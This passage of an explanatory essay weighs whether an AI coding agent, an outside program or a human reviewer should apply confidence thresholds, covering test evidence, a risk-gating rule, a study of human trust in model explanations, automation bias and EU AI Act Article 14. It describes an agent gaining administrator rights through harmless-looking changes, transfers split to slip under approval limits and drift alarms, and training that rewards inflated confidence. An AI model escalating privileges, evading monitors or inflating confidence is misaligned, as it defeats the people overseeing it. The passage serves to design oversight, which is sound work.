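Suppose the agent reports 0.9, and 90% of changes with that report are correct, so the odds that the change is correct are 9 to 1. The company then runs tests that 95% of correct changes pass but only 30% of faulty ones do. If the change passes, the odds become 9 × 0.95/0.30, or 28.5 to 1, and the probability that it is correct rises to 0.97. If it fails, the odds become 9 × 0.05/0.70, or about 0.64 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.39.

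These figures assume that someone other than the agent wrote the tests. If the agent wrote them under the same false leap-year rule, a change with that fault passes as often as a correct one, so the company can't learn from a pass whether the change has the fault. LawZero's Predictor would be another source of evidence if used as a gate, though it might have learned the same false rule.

### Capacity and unobserved risk

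The agent's confidence describes one action, but some dangers appear only over many. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a rule for an outside program that allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε.

Here S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, B is an upper bound on the risks that the program cannot observe in the action itself, and ε is a safety margin. S is not the agent's stated confidence. The program calculates it from past behaviour, as the probability that the action fits the agent's normal pattern. B is the sum of three terms:

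- Uncertainty (U) grows as the agent's recent behaviour drifts away from its earlier behaviour.
- Structural bias (SB) grows when the system treats some groups of people differently from others.
- The reality gap (RG) grows when actions that look harmless one at a time form a suspicious sequence.

Suppose S is 0.95 for a routine change, U and RG are both 0.05, SB is 0 and ε is 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.15, so the program allows the change. Then suppose the agent makes six small changes in an hour that together would give it administrator rights. Each one looks normal, so S is still 0.95, but RG rises to 0.9. The right-hand side is now 1.00, so the program blocks the action. The agent's confidence that its sixth change will work contains no information about what the six changes do together.

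Marín and Chaudhary give an example in which an attacker tries to send five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within 30 minutes. Each is below the $5,000 threshold at which a second person must approve a transfer. After four transfers, the drift measure is 0.002 bits, far below its alarm level of 0.085. A separate rule about sequences blocks the fifth transfer, but by then the attacker has moved $19,200.

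In the other example, an agent screens 500 loan applications, and its rejection rate for a minority group climbs from 12% towards 38%. The program detects the growing gap and intervenes after 300 applications. A standard significance test would not have detected it until about the 408th.

Both examples use assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how often their software catches real problems. They describe the inequality as a design principle. The software runs a series of separate checks, any of which can block an action, rather than subtracting B from S.

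Their stated aim is to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. Yet the rewards that tune the drift alarm don't favour caution. A correct block earns 1.5 and a needless one −2, while correctly allowing an action earns 0.5 and missing an anomaly −1. If a is the probability of an anomaly, blocking is better when

1.5a − 2(1 − a) ≥ −a + 0.5(1 − a),

which means a ≥ 0.5. The alarm would learn to block only actions that are more likely anomalous than not, whereas the billing company wants to stop any change with more than a 10% chance of being faulty.

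The inequality also leaves out the stakes. On an ordinary day, it would allow an action with S = 0.7 whether a mistake cost ten dollars or ten million. The company could adapt it by setting S to the agent's reported confidence, B to the most that report might be too high, and ε to the cost-based threshold. Suppose the agent reports 0.95. On billing work, past results show that its reports are at most 0.03 too high, which leaves 0.92, so the program merges the change. On payroll, where the company has few past results, the reports might be 0.20 too high, which leaves 0.75, so the program sends the change to a reviewer. If 0.75 were the true probability, merging would lose 2.5 on average, while a review would gain 3.5. Once the company knows the average error on payroll, it can subtract that instead of the worst case.

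### What people infer from an explanation

A reviewer could notice problems that neither the agent nor the program was designed to detect. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's account may do worse than a simple program. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions. For each question, the participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows how well each source distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

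| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's token probabilities | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People scored only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the exam questions, they also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations shown to another 179 people. The models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", at three lengths. Both the phrase and the length had a strong effect on people's estimates. People trusted short explanations more than a bare statement of about nine words, and they trusted long explanations most. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text didn't help people tell right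 answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then kept only the estimates from cases where the phrase happened to match the model's token probabilities, such as "not sure" with a low probability. These estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, perhaps because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

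On the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Being able to override the model was of little use to these participants, who were weaker in the subject than the model.

The participants were not experts, the models are old, and the researchers selected questions that made the two exam models wrong about half the time. A programmer who can run the eleven lines is in a much better position than they were. The results are most relevant when a reviewer has little besides the agent's explanation, which may happen when an agent works in an unfamiliar field or produces more than anyone can read. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* adds that people take a model's hedged wording as an expression of belief, although the model learned the wording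 from training on human preferences.

### When trust reduces checking

An accurate confidence number can also make a reviewer less careful. In the review example, 40 of the 100 faults are in the 100 changes with the lowest confidence numbers, and 60 are in the other 900. Suppose the insurer requires a review of every change. A reviewer who sees no confidence numbers reads every change with the same care and catches 90 faults.

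With the numbers, the reviewer concentrates on the doubtful changes and catches 38 of their 40 faults, but skims the confident changes and catches only 30 of their 60. The total falls from 90 to 68, even though the numbers contain information about where the faults are. Unless the company values the time saved, it should show the numbers only if the reviewer still catches at least 52 of those 60 faults, or 87%.

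The report now affects the outcome through the reviewer's reaction. A faulty change has a 5% chance of getting past the reviewer if it carries a low number and a 50% chance if it carries a high one. As with the release rule, training that rewards merged changes would favour high numbers.

The company would also miss the problem in its records. Of the 900 confident changes, 840 are correct, or 93%. If the company counts every accepted change as correct, its records will show 870, or 97%. The agent's confidence will look better justified than it is, partly because the reviewer relied on it instead of checking, and the reviewer may then check even less.

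To break this circle, the company could hide the confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. It could also plant known faults in some changes, give those changes high confidence scores and count how many of the faults the reviewer catches.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written this concern into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

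- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

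These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

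Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company may let a program apply a threshold as long as people can monitor and overrule it. It also doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough for the reviewer to catch 52 faults instead of 30. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the providers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the billing example, the supplier can warn the reviewer about automation bias, but the company decides how many changes the reviewer must check in a day.

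### Where each holder does best

The agent should apply the threshold when mistakes are easy to undo and it has information that nobody else could use in time. For example, it can decide to look up a calendar rule mid-task, or to hold back a change because one test would not run. It is a poor choice to make the final merge decision if its training rewarded merging, or if it applies a threshold as gradually as GPT-4o did.

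A program works best for large numbers of similar decisions, if the company knows G and L and has checked the agent's confidence against past results on the same kind of work. It applies the 0.9 threshold to the thousandth change the same way as to the first, and it can track patterns across all of them. But unless someone has programmed it to check for this, it will keep applying the same threshold after the supplier replaces the model and the old calibration no longer holds.

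People are most useful when the question is about what the company wants or permits, when nobody can say in advance how much harm a wrong decision would do, or when the case is unlike any in the records. For example, a person should decide whether the agent may use the administrator's password it found, however sure the agent is that the password works. People also need independent evidence and few enough cases to study each one properly.

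A company can also divide the power unequally, so that any of the three can stop an action but only a person can relax the rule. Marín and Chaudhary build a version of this into their software, which may shut the agent down or tighten its own limits but may not loosen them. An attacker then can't trick the software into loosening its limits, but a rule that has become too strict stays that way until someone relaxes it.

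More vetoes also mean more needless reviews. If the agent, the program and a person each stopped a random 10% of correct changes, together they would stop 27%. Each review costs the company 4, so an extra check that sends 80 correct changes to review costs 320. Each additional fault it catches saves 40, or 36 after paying for the review, so the check must catch at least nine more faults to pay for itself.
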